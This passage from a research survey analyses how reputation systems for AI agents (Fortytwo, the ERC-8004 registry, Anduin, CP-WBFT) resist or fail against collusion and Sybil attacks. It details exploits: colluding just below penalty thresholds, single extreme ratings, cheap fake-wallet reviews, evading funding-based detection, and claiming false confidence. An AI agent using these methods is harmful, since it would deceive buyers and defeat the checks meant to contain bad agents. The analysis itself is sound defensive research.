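The full design has other protections that the Sybil experiment, which compares ranking formulas, does not test. The operator checks 1% to 5% of caller–callee–task combinations in each reporting period, asks the called agents to confirm the number of calls, gives new identities less influence at first, and looks for tight clusters with sudden increases in mutual calls.

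A clique of ten has 90 possible caller–callee pairs, so random audits would soon reach it. But the calls really took place, and the accomplices would confirm them, so an auditor would have to judge the quality of the work to find anything wrong. Attackers could also add calls gradually to avoid a sudden increase. Honest travel, booking and payment agents that work together every day would form the same kind of tight cluster that the operator is looking for. The paper recommends auditing such cases before imposing any penalty, which is safer for honest partners than automatically reducing their scores.

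### Fortytwo and the penalty for mutual support

Fortytwo, a network of independently owned computers, called nodes, that answer users' questions with LLMs, includes an automatic penalty. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), who work for the company that builds the network, describe its design and tests in *Fortytwo*.

Each node answers the question and compares pairs of answers from other nodes, briefly explaining which is better. The network combines the comparisons into a ranking, giving more weight to nodes with higher reputations. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this approach answered 85.9% correctly, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among the same models.

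A node's reputation rises when its comparisons match the final ranking and when its own answer wins, so after the entry tests, reputation mostly measures agreement with the group. If colluders gain enough weight to decide the ranking, the system will reward them for agreeing with each other and penalise honest nodes for disagreeing. Tests with known answers provide an outside check, but a node has to pass them again only if its reputation falls too low, so colluders whose reputations stay high avoid them.

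To detect collusion, Fortytwo tracks how often node A ranks node B's answer in the top half. If A ranked answers at random in a group of 35, this would happen about 51% of the time. The suggested threshold is 1.2 times that rate, or 62%. Above it, the weight shrinks:

share of weight kept = e^(−strength × (support rate − threshold))

The suggested strength is 10 to 20. The table applies the formula to a group of 35.

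| How often A ranks B in the top half | Weight kept at strength 10 | Weight kept at strength 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% (chance) | 100% | 100% |
| 61% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 44% | 19% |
| 80% | 16% | 3% |
| 100% | 2% | Below 0.1% |

Colluders that always support each other lose almost all their weight, but those that know the threshold can avoid the penalty completely. Over 100 rounds, each can rank its partner in the top half 61 times without penalty, choosing the rounds with the largest rewards and ranking its partner low in the others. This resembles the on-off attacks in the MiniRep experiments, except that these colluders can alternate indefinitely without crossing the threshold.

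Honest nodes may find the threshold harder to avoid. The 51% baseline assumes random rankings, but a good judge should often rank a strong node in the top half. If B's answers belong in the top half 80% of the time and A judges them correctly, A's support for B looks like collusion and the weight falls by at least 84%. This can happen even if B doesn't support A in return, because the formula counts support in only one direction. Copies of the same model may also prefer each other's answers, and almost half of the nodes in the company's main test ran on GPT-OSS 120B.

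A fairer test would compare A's support for B with how other nodes rank B. If everyone ranks B highly, A's support is unremarkable. Even then, a specialist that supports a correct but unpopular answer could look like an accomplice.

Larin and colleagues state that in their simulations, running more than one colluding identity was never profitable when the penalty strength was above 10. They report this in one sentence, without profit figures. The result also depends on entry to the network costing far more than operating in it. Long entry tests could make entry that expensive, but honest newcomers would have to take them too, and an attacker with one good model can use it to pass the tests once for each identity.

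The formula behind the claim is also stricter than the actual penalty rule. It calculates an attacker's revenue by penalizing all support between the attacker's identities, without subtracting the threshold. Under this formula, at strength 10, two identities that support each other only as often as chance would predict lose more than 99% of their revenue. Colluders that stay below the threshold would lose nothing under the actual rule, so the calculation is little help in predicting how the penalty would affect them.

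In a separate test, accuracy stayed above 70% when up to 30% of nodes gave random or hostile rankings. That share is within the classical one-third bound, although Larin and colleagues describe the result as exceeding it. They credit reputation weighting with much of the resilience. Without attackers, removing the weighting lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by only 1.7 points. The test did not include nodes that first earned a good reputation and then supported each other just below the threshold.

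## What a public agent reputation registry recorded in 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from theorems, simulations and laboratory groups. Since January 2026, strangers have also rated AI agents in a public record that follows ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted over 170,000 agents and over 150,000 ratings, but concluded that buyers could not yet use the ratings to decide which agents to trust.

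### What the registry stores

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, so no single company can alter or delete its entries. People and programs use it through wallets, each with its own address, and pay a small fee, called gas, for each entry they add. Anyone can create as many wallets as they like. ERC-8004 specifies three programs, called registries, that run on the ledger under fixed rules.

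The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the services through which other programs can reach it. The identity is a token that its owner can sell, and Singh (2026) warns in *What is ERC-8004?* that the agent's reputation transfers to the buyer.

The Reputation Registry holds the ratings. Any wallet can rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. Reviewers don't have to register or show that they have ever dealt with the agent. A rating is a number with a set number of decimals, up to two tags that name what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details. For example, SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* records an uptime of 99.77% as 9977 with two decimals. Reviewers can revoke their ratings, but the ledger keeps the revoked ones and marks them. Anyone can attach a reply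 to a rating. According to Quicknode, a company with a website for browsing the registries, the registry takes the reviewer's address from the transaction, so nobody can post a rating in another wallet's name.

The Validation Registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three blockchains.

The Reputation Registry gives agents no official score. One of its functions averages the ratings from whichever reviewers and tags the caller selects, so two buyers can get different averages for the same agent. According to Singh, people who discussed the proposal feared that a single official number would encourage monopoly and gaming. Within the containment loop, ERC-8004 broadcasts and stores reports but leaves scoring, down-weighting and isolation to each reader.

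### Two restrictions that the designers removed

Earlier versions of the standard had tighter rules. In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent authorised each client to rate it when it accepted the client's task. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) kept this permission requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. It also warned that requiring permission only partly prevents spam, since Sybil identities could still inflate the reputation of fake agents. In the standard's discussion thread (also titled *ERC-8004*), a participant asked the designers to drop the requirement because it inhibited feedback without solving this problem. The version that went live in January 2026 has neither the permission requirement nor the score limit.

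Removing the permission helped because a dishonest agent could no longer avoid complaints by refusing to authorise the customers it meant to cheat. But it also made bad-mouthing much easier, since the permission had kept out false complaints from strangers. Ballot stuffing had always been possible because an agent could authorise its own accomplices.

### Who registered and who rated

BNB Smart Chain and Base are separate blockchains that run the same kind of programs as Ethereum, with lower fees.

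| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents had a valid file that listed a service. Fewer may have had a working one, because Xiong and colleagues' classification counts any service that a file declares, although their summary calls these services live. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file. Across the registry, 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, share the same description of a trading agent that works across several blockchains.

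Empty registrations can be harmless, because an owner may reserve an identity before building the agent. Some platforms also register agents for other people. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different wallets. Ratings of empty registrations are harder to explain. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file when the study ended, so a buyer could not have found their services through the registry.

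Agents also rarely rate each other. A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that ordinary wallets give most of the feedback and that the network of ratings is sparse. Some of those wallets may belong to unregistered agents, but the record looks more like a public review site than gossip among peers.

### Numbers on different scales

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for an average rating to be trustworthy. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few false ratings must not move the average far. Each rating must reflect a real interaction. Manipulating the average must cost more than the manipulator can gain. They conclude that the registry met none of these conditions.

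The first condition is not met, because the standard lets reviewers choose their own tags and scales. On BNB Smart Chain, ratings for "personality" ran from 65 to 95. On Ethereum, "health-check" ratings were 3 or 4, apparently out of 5. On Base, "miner-vouch" was always 1, "trade" was always 0, and "revenues" went up to 4,971. If an agent has a review of 4 out of 5, a 1 for being reachable and a revenue report of 1,600, its average is 535.

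Selecting a single tag doesn't always make ratings comparable. Nineteen ratings on Ethereum carried the tag "review". About half were 4 or lower and about a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers were probably scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. A buyer that assumes a 100-point scale would mistake a 4 out of 5 for a very low score.

Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* deals with part of this problem by computing its own score. It averages only values between 0 and 100 that are filed under a fixed list of tags that several publishers use for scores. This keeps revenue out of the average, but it still treats a 4 out of 5 the same as a 4 out of 100.

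Ratings also stay on the blockchain where the reviewer wrote them. For 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the average rating on one chain was almost unrelated to the average on the other (a correlation of 0.05). So an agent with a bad record can start over on another chain.

### Moving an average

A mean has a breakdown point of effectively zero, and the registry makes this easy to exploit because it accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants the mean to be T. After one more rating, x, the mean is (nm + x) / (n + 1). Setting this equal to T gives

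x = (n + 1)T − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker could bring that mean down to 0 with a single rating of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. Further honest ratings would mean the attacker has to enter a larger negative number, but they would not make the attack more expensive.

If readers ignore values outside the range from 0 to 100, the attacker needs more ratings. With k ratings at the maximum, V, the mean becomes (nm + kV) / (n + k). This reaches T when k is at least

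n(T − m) / (V − T)

rounded up to a whole number. For example, an agent with ten ratings and a mean of 80 needs 10 × 10 / 10, or ten, ratings of 100 to reach 90. The new mean is then (800 + 1,000) / 20.

Few agents had as many as ten ratings. The average number of ratings per rated agent was 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base. Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to tags that appeared to use a scale of 100. On each chain, the median agent needed one extra rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer such ratings.

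One rating cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Attacking the median agent took only one rating, so Xiong and colleagues give the same figures as the median cost of an attack. They leave out the small fee for funding a new wallet.

Lowering a high score takes far fewer ratings than raising a low one. By the same reasoning, bringing the mean of n ratings down from m to T takes n(m − T) / T zeros. If the threshold is 90, a zero is 90 points below it and a rating of 100 is only 10 points above it, so one zero cancels nine perfect ratings. The table uses the median fee on Base.

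| Existing ratings | Attacker's aim | Ratings needed | Cost on Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mean 80 | Raise the mean to 90 | 1 | $0.003 |
| 10, mean 80 | Raise the mean to 90 | 10 | $0.03 |
| 1,552, mean 80 | Raise the mean to 90 | 1,552 | $4.19 |
| 1,552, mean 99.9 | Lower the mean below 90 | 171 | $0.46 |

Using the median instead would protect the heavily rated agent in the last row. But if all ten ratings in the second row were 80, adding ten ratings of 100 would also raise the median to 90. A robust formula therefore gives little protection when false ratings are this cheap and most agents have only a few honest ones.

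To estimate what an attack could gain, Xiong and colleagues looked at payments that agents on Base had received through x402, a system for paying over ordinary web requests. The agents to whom they could attribute payments had received a median total of $0.70, which is 259 times the median cost of an attack, and a mean of $16.74.

This comparison probably exaggerates how profitable an attack on a typical agent would be, because past income isn't the same as the extra profit from a higher score, and the figures leave out agents with no attributable payments. But the figures also leave out payments made through a shared escrow account. Xiong and colleagues do not claim to show that manipulated scores caused financial losses. They also did not test whether low-scoring agents were the ones that behaved badly, which containment depends on.

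### Ratings without evidence of an interaction

The optional file attached to a rating can include proof of payment or a reference to a task. Neither was present for 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all on BNB Smart Chain. An early example on Ethereum, Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), gives an agent 80 points with a comment that the way "they've standardized agent interactions" will change the industry, but it mentions no task or purchase.

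Reviewers could have been real customers who didn't attach any evidence. Xiong and colleagues checked this on Base by looking for reviewers that had ever made the kind of transfer x402 uses, in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The test was lenient because it counted payments to anyone, not just to the agent the reviewer rated.

The missing payments are strong evidence that few ratings came from paying customers, but they don't prove that the other ratings were false. A monitoring service, for example, doesn't need to buy anything from an agent to give a useful rating of whether it responds.

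Attaching evidence to a rating didn't guarantee that the rating was genuine, because the registry doesn't verify the evidence. On Base, the researchers' test for Sybil identities flagged 92.6% of ratings that claimed proof of payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

### Tracing wallets to their first funder

That test works because a new wallet usually needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay for gas, and the ledger shows who sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back through its first funders. If wallet F first funded A and B, and A first funded C, then A, B and C all belong to F's group. A and B also belong to F's group if F funded them on different blockchains. Reviewers that share a funder in this way count as Sybils.

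| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one such rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged wallets wrote nearly all the ratings. Across the three chains, only about 6,000 agents, or 3.5% of those registered, would still have any ratings if those from flagged wallets were removed.

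The rule can wrongly link honest reviewers. An exchange may send currency to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, and all of them would share a first funder. A platform that gives new users a little currency for their first fees would create the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs on the ledger) as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges or platforms that use ordinary wallets. They also give no error rate, and measuring one would require knowing who controls each wallet.

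The rule can also miss Sybils. An attacker could fund each wallet from a different source, buy wallets that already have a history, or send the money through a smart contract. The study found one operator on Base who had used a single contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 never made another transaction. The researchers found this group by looking up who had triggered the funding, which their main rule doesn't do. The rule would also miss friends or business partners who praise each other from separately funded wallets. If marketplaces adopted it, attackers would have more reason to hide their funding than they did in early 2026.

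Some groups of wallets rated agents in patterns that make it unlikely their shared funding was a coincidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. Of these ratings, 73% gave a score of exactly 70, and 6,295 appeared within 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine linked wallets wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings gave a score of 100.

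It is less clear how many flagged reviewers were trying to deceive anyone. On Ethereum, much of the activity looks like promotion. Among agents with both flagged and other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the mean rating by a median of 11 points, and by 16 points for agents that listed a service. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings lowered the mean by a median of 9 points. On Base, they hardly changed it. They also covered 94% of the rated agents there that listed a service and 98.5% of those with no registration file. An attacker promoting its own agents would have little reason to rate nearly every agent.

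Xiong and colleagues interpret the patterns in the largest groups as automated "reputation seeding". A rating company whose software uses many wallets could produce similar patterns, especially on Base, where many tags concern contract risk and other risk checks. A buyer that counted the company's wallets as separate raters would still be misled. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the ratings lack independence than that most were fraudulent.

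### Defences that the standard leaves to others

In the later draft, the designers describe the standard's contribution as making the signals public in a common format, and they expect other organisations to build reputation systems on top. They did not present the average of all ratings as a trustworthy score. Singh defends ERC-8004 on the same grounds. Xiong and colleagues accept that the designers intended this, but argue that the three defences the standard points to don't yet work.

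The first is to select reviewers. According to the documentation for *erc8004*, a software library for reading the registries, a caller must supply a list of reviewers to get an average, as a precaution against Sybil identities. But the registry also provides the addresses of everyone who has rated an agent, and a caller can pass that list back unfiltered. To choose well, the caller needs to know which reviewers are honest. The standard's designers expected reputation systems for reviewers to fill this gap, but Xiong and colleagues report that none exist yet.

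The second defence, selecting ratings by tag, fails when reviewers use the same tag with different scales. The third is to let outside services compute scores. Helixa, for example, ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base. This helps only Helixa's users, and Xiong and colleagues point out that any outside service still has to work from ratings that are cheap to fake. A service could collect other evidence, but its users would then rely more on the service than on the public record.

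### Proposed changes and the standard since May

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the proposers of ERC-8004 and revised their paper in response to the feedback. They do not publish the reply, so it isn't clear which findings or recommendations the proposers accept. The paper recommends six changes:

- The standard should define one test for whether an agent is live. Search tools should hide agents that fail it and attach no reputation to them.
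- A public list should give each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, and define one tag for overall ratings.
- The registry should offer a median or trimmed mean, limit how much each reviewer can contribute, and give more weight to scores with many separate reviewers who have evidence.
- Each rating should refer to a payment or task that others can verify. If that is too strict at first, summaries should count ratings with and without evidence separately.
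- Influence should cost more when more is at stake, for example through a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
- A standard filter should group reviewers by shared funding or verified identity and limit the influence of each group. An agent's owner should also be unable to rate it from other wallets in the same funding group.

Limiting each reviewer would deal with obvious abuses, such as the wallet on Base that rated one agent 1,181 times. It would do little against an attacker with 1,181 wallets, which is why the last recommendation is to limit funding groups. But that limit would give all the customers of one exchange the influence of a single reviewer. If the filter made an exception for the exchange, attackers could fund their wallets through it too. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested the combined design.

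Other developers have proposed additions. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, the builders of AgentBond suggest that agents lock up their own money and forfeit it to the client if they fail. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8183, a separate draft standard from March 2026 that Crapis, who co-wrote ERC-8004, helped to write. It holds a client's payment in escrow while an evaluator judges the work, and the outcome can feed into the agent's ERC-8004 reputation. This would tie more ratings to actual jobs, but it relies on the evaluator being honest.

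The basic rules had not changed by 9 September 2026, when Singh described the standard as still a draft. Any wallet could rate an agent unless it belonged to the agent's owner or operators, and there was no official score. The identity and reputation registries were running on more than twenty networks. The Validation Registry was still missing from the official deployment because its designers had withdrawn it for rework with specialists in trusted hardware, which can prove what program a computer ran.

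## Whether payment records make manipulation expensive

A false rating in the ERC-8004 registry costs a fraction of a cent on the cheapest blockchains, and the reviewer doesn't have to buy anything first. Faking a purchase from someone else's business is harder because the attacker has to pay real money. Ramji and colleagues use this difference in Anduin, a rating system based only on payments agents have already made. Their data cover 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, which 162,882 buyers made to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent.

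Such small purchases rule out some other protections, such as paying an evaluator a $1 minimum to judge a one-cent job. Anduin also uses no deposits, certificates or reviews.

In *Anduin*, Ramji and colleagues dismiss voluntary reviews as too rare, citing Xiong and colleagues for a total of fewer than 4,000. But Xiong and colleagues counted over 150,000 ratings on three blockchains, including 3,058 on Ethereum, so the figure of fewer than 4,000 probably covers Ethereum alone. This fits a later count in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found 527,270 ratings on 26 networks as of 3 August 2026, of which 3,209 were on Ethereum. Reviews are therefore much more common than *Anduin* suggests, although few come with evidence of a purchase.

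### Routes through shared providers

Anduin builds a graph that links each buyer to the providers it has paid in the previous 90 days. In the simplest version, the weight of a link is the number of dollars paid. To advise a buyer, Anduin starts from the providers that the buyer already pays, finds other buyers that pay them (co-users), and looks at what else they buy. If a buyer's agent pays for weather data, and another customer of the weather service also pays a translation service, the translation service becomes a candidate.

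As in the maximum-flow scheme by Feldman and colleagues, the basic rating is the most that can flow from the buyer to the candidate if each link is a pipe whose capacity is the link's weight. A cut is any set of pipes whose removal would separate the buyer from the candidate. All the flow has to cross the cut, so finding one cut proves that the rating can't exceed the combined capacity of the pipes in it. The rating equals the capacity of the cut with the least capacity.

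Ramji and colleagues compare three versions of the rating on a small example with one known provider and one candidate:

| | Paid to the known provider | Paid to the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $4 | – |
| Co-user 1 | $8 | $8 |
| Co-user 2 | $1 | $1 |

- **Plain flow gives 4.** Only one pipe leaves the buyer, and it holds 4. The co-users have to share it, so the second one adds nothing.
- **Summed flow gives 5.** Each co-user gets its own copy of the buyer's pipe. Co-user 1 can carry 4 and co-user 2 can carry 1.
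- **Amplified flow gives 8.** The two copies form a shared pool of 8. Co-user 1 can now carry more than 4, because its own pipes hold 8.

Plain flow can't exceed the total that the buyer has paid to its known providers. No attacker can raise this limit, because only the buyer can make payments from its wallet. But several honest candidates may also reach the limit and tie, which happened for 78% of the buyers in the tests. The other two versions give extra credit when several co-users chose the same candidate.

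### Why extra identities don't beat the limit

An attacker that wants a buyer to choose the attacker's own provider, X, can create any number of wallets and move money between them for only the transaction fees. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers and that no honest co-user has ever paid X.

Under these assumptions, every route from the buyer to X must pass through one of the attacker's wallets. To get onto a route, a wallet has to pay a known provider, and the pipe from that provider to the wallet can hold only as much as the wallet paid. These pipes form a cut whose capacity is the total that the attacker's wallets have paid the known providers. If that total is m dollars, the rating of X can't exceed m, no matter how many wallets the attacker splits the money among.

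The same argument applies to amplified flow, because it enlarges only the pipes leaving the buyer, not those in the cut. In summed flow, each wallet contributes at most what it paid the known providers, so the total is again at most m.

In the small example, an attacker could tie with the honest candidate under plain flow by paying the known provider $4, but no payment would put it ahead. To win under summed flow, it would need to pay more than $5 using at least two wallets, because each wallet counts for at most the buyer's own $4. Under amplified flow, it would need to pay more than $8 using at least three. Extra wallets therefore help an attacker make full use of its money, but it still has to spend that money.

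This guarantee is possible because Anduin rates each provider from one buyer's viewpoint, which takes it outside Cheng and Friedman's proof about symmetric scores.

### Accuracy and attack cost together

Ramji and colleagues measured both how useful ratings were to buyers and how well they resisted manipulation, using the same data, because a rating that gave every provider the same score would be impossible to manipulate but useless. They computed ratings from payments in the 90 days before 21 June 2026, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Each buyer's list had 381 candidates on average. They also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to lift a new provider to a given position on every buyer's list.

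The paper compares Anduin with three simpler ratings. Usage counts all of a provider's buyers. Co-user spending adds up what co-users paid the candidate. Collaborative filtering, a standard method in online shops, counts the co-users that paid the candidate.

| Rating | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 5 | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
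| Co-user spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

Amplified flow was about as accurate as collaborative filtering, and it made an attacker's cost of reaching first place 23 times as high. The $8,259 cost is 20% of what the 813 buyers in the test had spent in the 90 days. Co-user spending fails because an attacker's wallet can make one tiny payment to a known provider and then a huge one to the attacker's own provider, so the attacker gets the money back.

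The advantage is smaller for lower positions. A place in the top 25 costs $554 under amplified flow, 11 times the cost under collaborative filtering but less than twice the cost under usage. If an agent compares several listed providers before choosing one, an attacker may not need first place.

The paper's highest accuracy for amplified flow in its main comparison, 23.6%, comes from a different version, which uses the logarithm of the amount paid so that one large payment doesn't dominate. The paper gives no attack cost for this version, and the cost could be much lower. Suppose the buyer and one honest co-user each paid a known provider $100, and the co-user also paid a candidate $100. If ratings are based on plain dollars, an attacker must spend $100 to match that candidate's rating. With natural logarithms, the candidate's rating is ln(101), or 4.62, and an attacker could reach 4.67 with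 49 wallets paying 10 cents each, for less than $7 including fees.

The accuracy differences are also small. With 813 buyers, accuracies of 23.6%, 23.2% and 22.8% correspond to about 192, 189 and 185 correct predictions. The argument for amplified flow over collaborative filtering therefore depends on how much it costs to attack.

Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider, instead of the dollars paid, raised accuracy to 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of the main cost comparison because they couldn't assign a dollar cost to waiting. An attacker could wait with many wallets at the same time, as with waiting periods for new identities.

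### What the $8,259 leaves out

The cost of manipulation varies widely between buyers. The biggest spender had paid $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, 2.3% of that. Taking first place on the ten biggest spenders' lists would cost $4,138. A payment to a popular provider counts on the list of every buyer that uses that provider, so taking first place on all 813 lists would cost an average of only about $10 per list.

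The 813 buyers are also a small part of the market. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days, and 813 of those tried a new provider that already had at least two buyers. Those 813 had spent $41,331, about 1% of all spending in the period. The test doesn't show how well the ratings would work for everyone else.

The cost calculation counts money paid to known providers as lost, even though the attacker receives the services it pays for. If the attacker needs weather data anyway, its ordinary purchases improve its provider's rating at almost no extra cost.

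Transaction fees create another loophole. In the version behind the $8,259, each payment adds its amount plus a standard fee of $0.017 to the weight of a link. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that x402 payments go through a facilitator, a service that submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the fee there. If the facilitator doesn't charge for this, an attacker could add $0.027 of weight with a one-cent purchase, and the $8,259 could fall by more than half. Weighting links by payment amount alone would close the loophole, and accuracy would drop only from 22.8% to 22.5%.

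### When the assumptions fail

A buyer's known providers include every provider it has paid at least once in the last 90 days. If one of them belongs to the attacker, the limit no longer holds for summed or amplified flow.

Suppose a buyer pays $1 to a fraudulent provider. The fraudster creates 1,000 wallets, each of which pays $1 to this provider and $1 to a second provider that the fraudster also owns. The fraudster keeps the money, so the only cost is 2,000 fees, or $34. The second provider now has a rating of 1,000 on the buyer's list. Under plain flow its rating would be 1, because the buyer spent only $1. Plain flow is much less useful for ranking, but it limits the damage from a bad provider that the buyer has already used.

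The assumption that no honest co-user has paid the attacker's provider can also fail. An attacker could offer a real discount or secretly refund its customers. If a co-user pays $10 and gets $10 back outside the payment record, it can raise the rating by up to $10 while the attacker loses nothing.

*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) describes a similar lure. A spam service promises a million free tokens to anyone who sends $1 and attracts 10,000 new wallets, so it has more payments and more revenue than a specialist background-check service with 50 expert customers. The paper's rating system, TraceRank, gives each payer a starting reputation based on outside evidence, such as the payer's trading record or social media activity. New wallets start at zero, so their payments add nothing to the spam service's score.

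TraceRank therefore depends on whoever supplies the starting reputations. Its published formula also gives a provider a weighted average of its payers' reputations, so an attacker can harm a rival by paying it from wallets with no reputation. If a reputable customer has paid a provider $100, about 464 one-cent payments from new wallets on the same day would halve the reputation the provider gets from that customer. The attacker would spend less than $5 before fees. Shi and Joo report no tests of TraceRank's accuracy or resistance to attack.

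Anduin doesn't have this weakness, because a new payment can never lower anyone's rating. An attacker can push a rival down the list only by raising another provider above it.

### How much of the payment record is genuine

Ling and colleagues studied 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They sorted the payments by whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets.

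| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| From a wallet to itself, or within a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Within a linked group that isn't completely closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a recipient outside any group they identified | 15.0% | 29.1% |

The study linked wallets mainly through shared sources of funding, which doesn't prove deliberate inflation, so it calls only the closed payments fictitious. In one linked group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments totaling $415,765 to a single recipient, and 98% of that money returned to the wallet that had funded the group. A ranking by number of payments would have put that recipient near the top.

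In Anduin, circular payments don't improve a provider's place on a buyer's list unless wallets in the circle also pay that buyer's known providers. But the same activity makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but don't describe grouping wallets by owner. If one operator runs 50 wallets that buy the same services in the same order, a method based on co-users will predict their purchases easily without helping any independent buyer choose.

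The shares found by Ling and colleagues may not apply to Anduin's data, because the largest campaigns ran in November and December 2025, before Anduin's data begin. The finding that the typical pair among the 40 largest recipients had no payers in common may matter more. Anduin needs shared customers to connect one provider to another, so in such a market it could not reach many providers from a given buyer. However, the 813 test buyers had long candidate lists, which included their actual next provider 91% of the time.

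Like other ratings computed from one evaluator's viewpoint, Anduin can't help new buyers. Ramji and colleagues suggest that they start with a list of approved providers, but this makes them rely on an authority again. Anduin also makes errors when several agents share a wallet, because it treats all their purchases as one buyer's choices.

### Being chosen and being good

The accuracy test measures whether Anduin predicts the next provider a buyer will pay, not whether that provider delivered what it promised. The test would count a success even if Anduin ranked a fraudulent provider first and the buyer paid it and received nothing.

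Repeat purchases would be better evidence of satisfaction, but 51% of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment. A single payment could mean the buyer was unhappy or needed the service only once. The buyers also made their choices without seeing Anduin's ratings, so the study can't show whether the ratings would have led them to better providers.

The researchers work for Circle, which issues USDC, the currency that most x402 payments settle in, and offers payment tools for agents. Circle benefits if people see payment records as a sound basis for trust. Anyone can check the proof, but Circle's interest is a reason to want independent tests of the accuracy and cost figures.

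### Whether it could isolate a bad agent

Anduin has no way to record a complaint. If a provider starts cheating its customers, their payments, including those from new victims, still count toward its rating until they fall outside the 90-day window. A cheated buyer will also get recommendations based on what the provider's other customers buy, since Anduin treats the cheater as a known provider.

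The buyer can fix this for itself by removing the fraud from its list of known providers and refusing to deal with it again. This isolation is based on first-hand experience and doesn't warn anyone else. A market could also let agents deal only with providers above a minimum rating. This would keep out most unknown attackers, but also honest newcomers, and it wouldn't remove an established provider that turns bad.

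Adding complaints would bring back the risk of bad-mouthing. Accepting them only from paying customers would help little when a purchase costs one cent. A stricter rule could use the same routes as the rating, so that a co-user's complaint could subtract no more than the co-user had paid to the buyer's known providers. If all those providers were honest, an attacker that had paid them m dollars could lower a rival's rating by at most m. But a genuine victim that had paid them only a few cents would have almost no influence. Ramji and colleagues neither propose nor test such a rule.

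## Whether the majority of LLM agents is honest and independent

Votes, confirmations and peer ratings can contain a bad agent only if enough of the other agents are honest and reasonably independent. The theorems assume both conditions. Evidence on whether real groups of LLM agents meet them comes from small laboratory tests, comparisons of the mistakes that different models make, and two large populations of agents that were not set up to study reputation.

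### Six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reports the most optimistic result. Groups of seven agents gave correct answers even when six were "malicious", far beyond the one-third bound. The groups used CP-WBFT, the confidence-based method that did badly in the SAC experiments.

Under CP-WBFT, each answer comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. An agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. If six agents answer 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and one answers 35 with a confidence of 0.9, the group's answer is 35.

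The same rule lets one liar claiming a confidence of 1.0 beat six honest agents at 0.95. CP-WBFT can therefore tolerate six faulty agents when confidence is a good guide to correctness, but otherwise a single one can make it fail.

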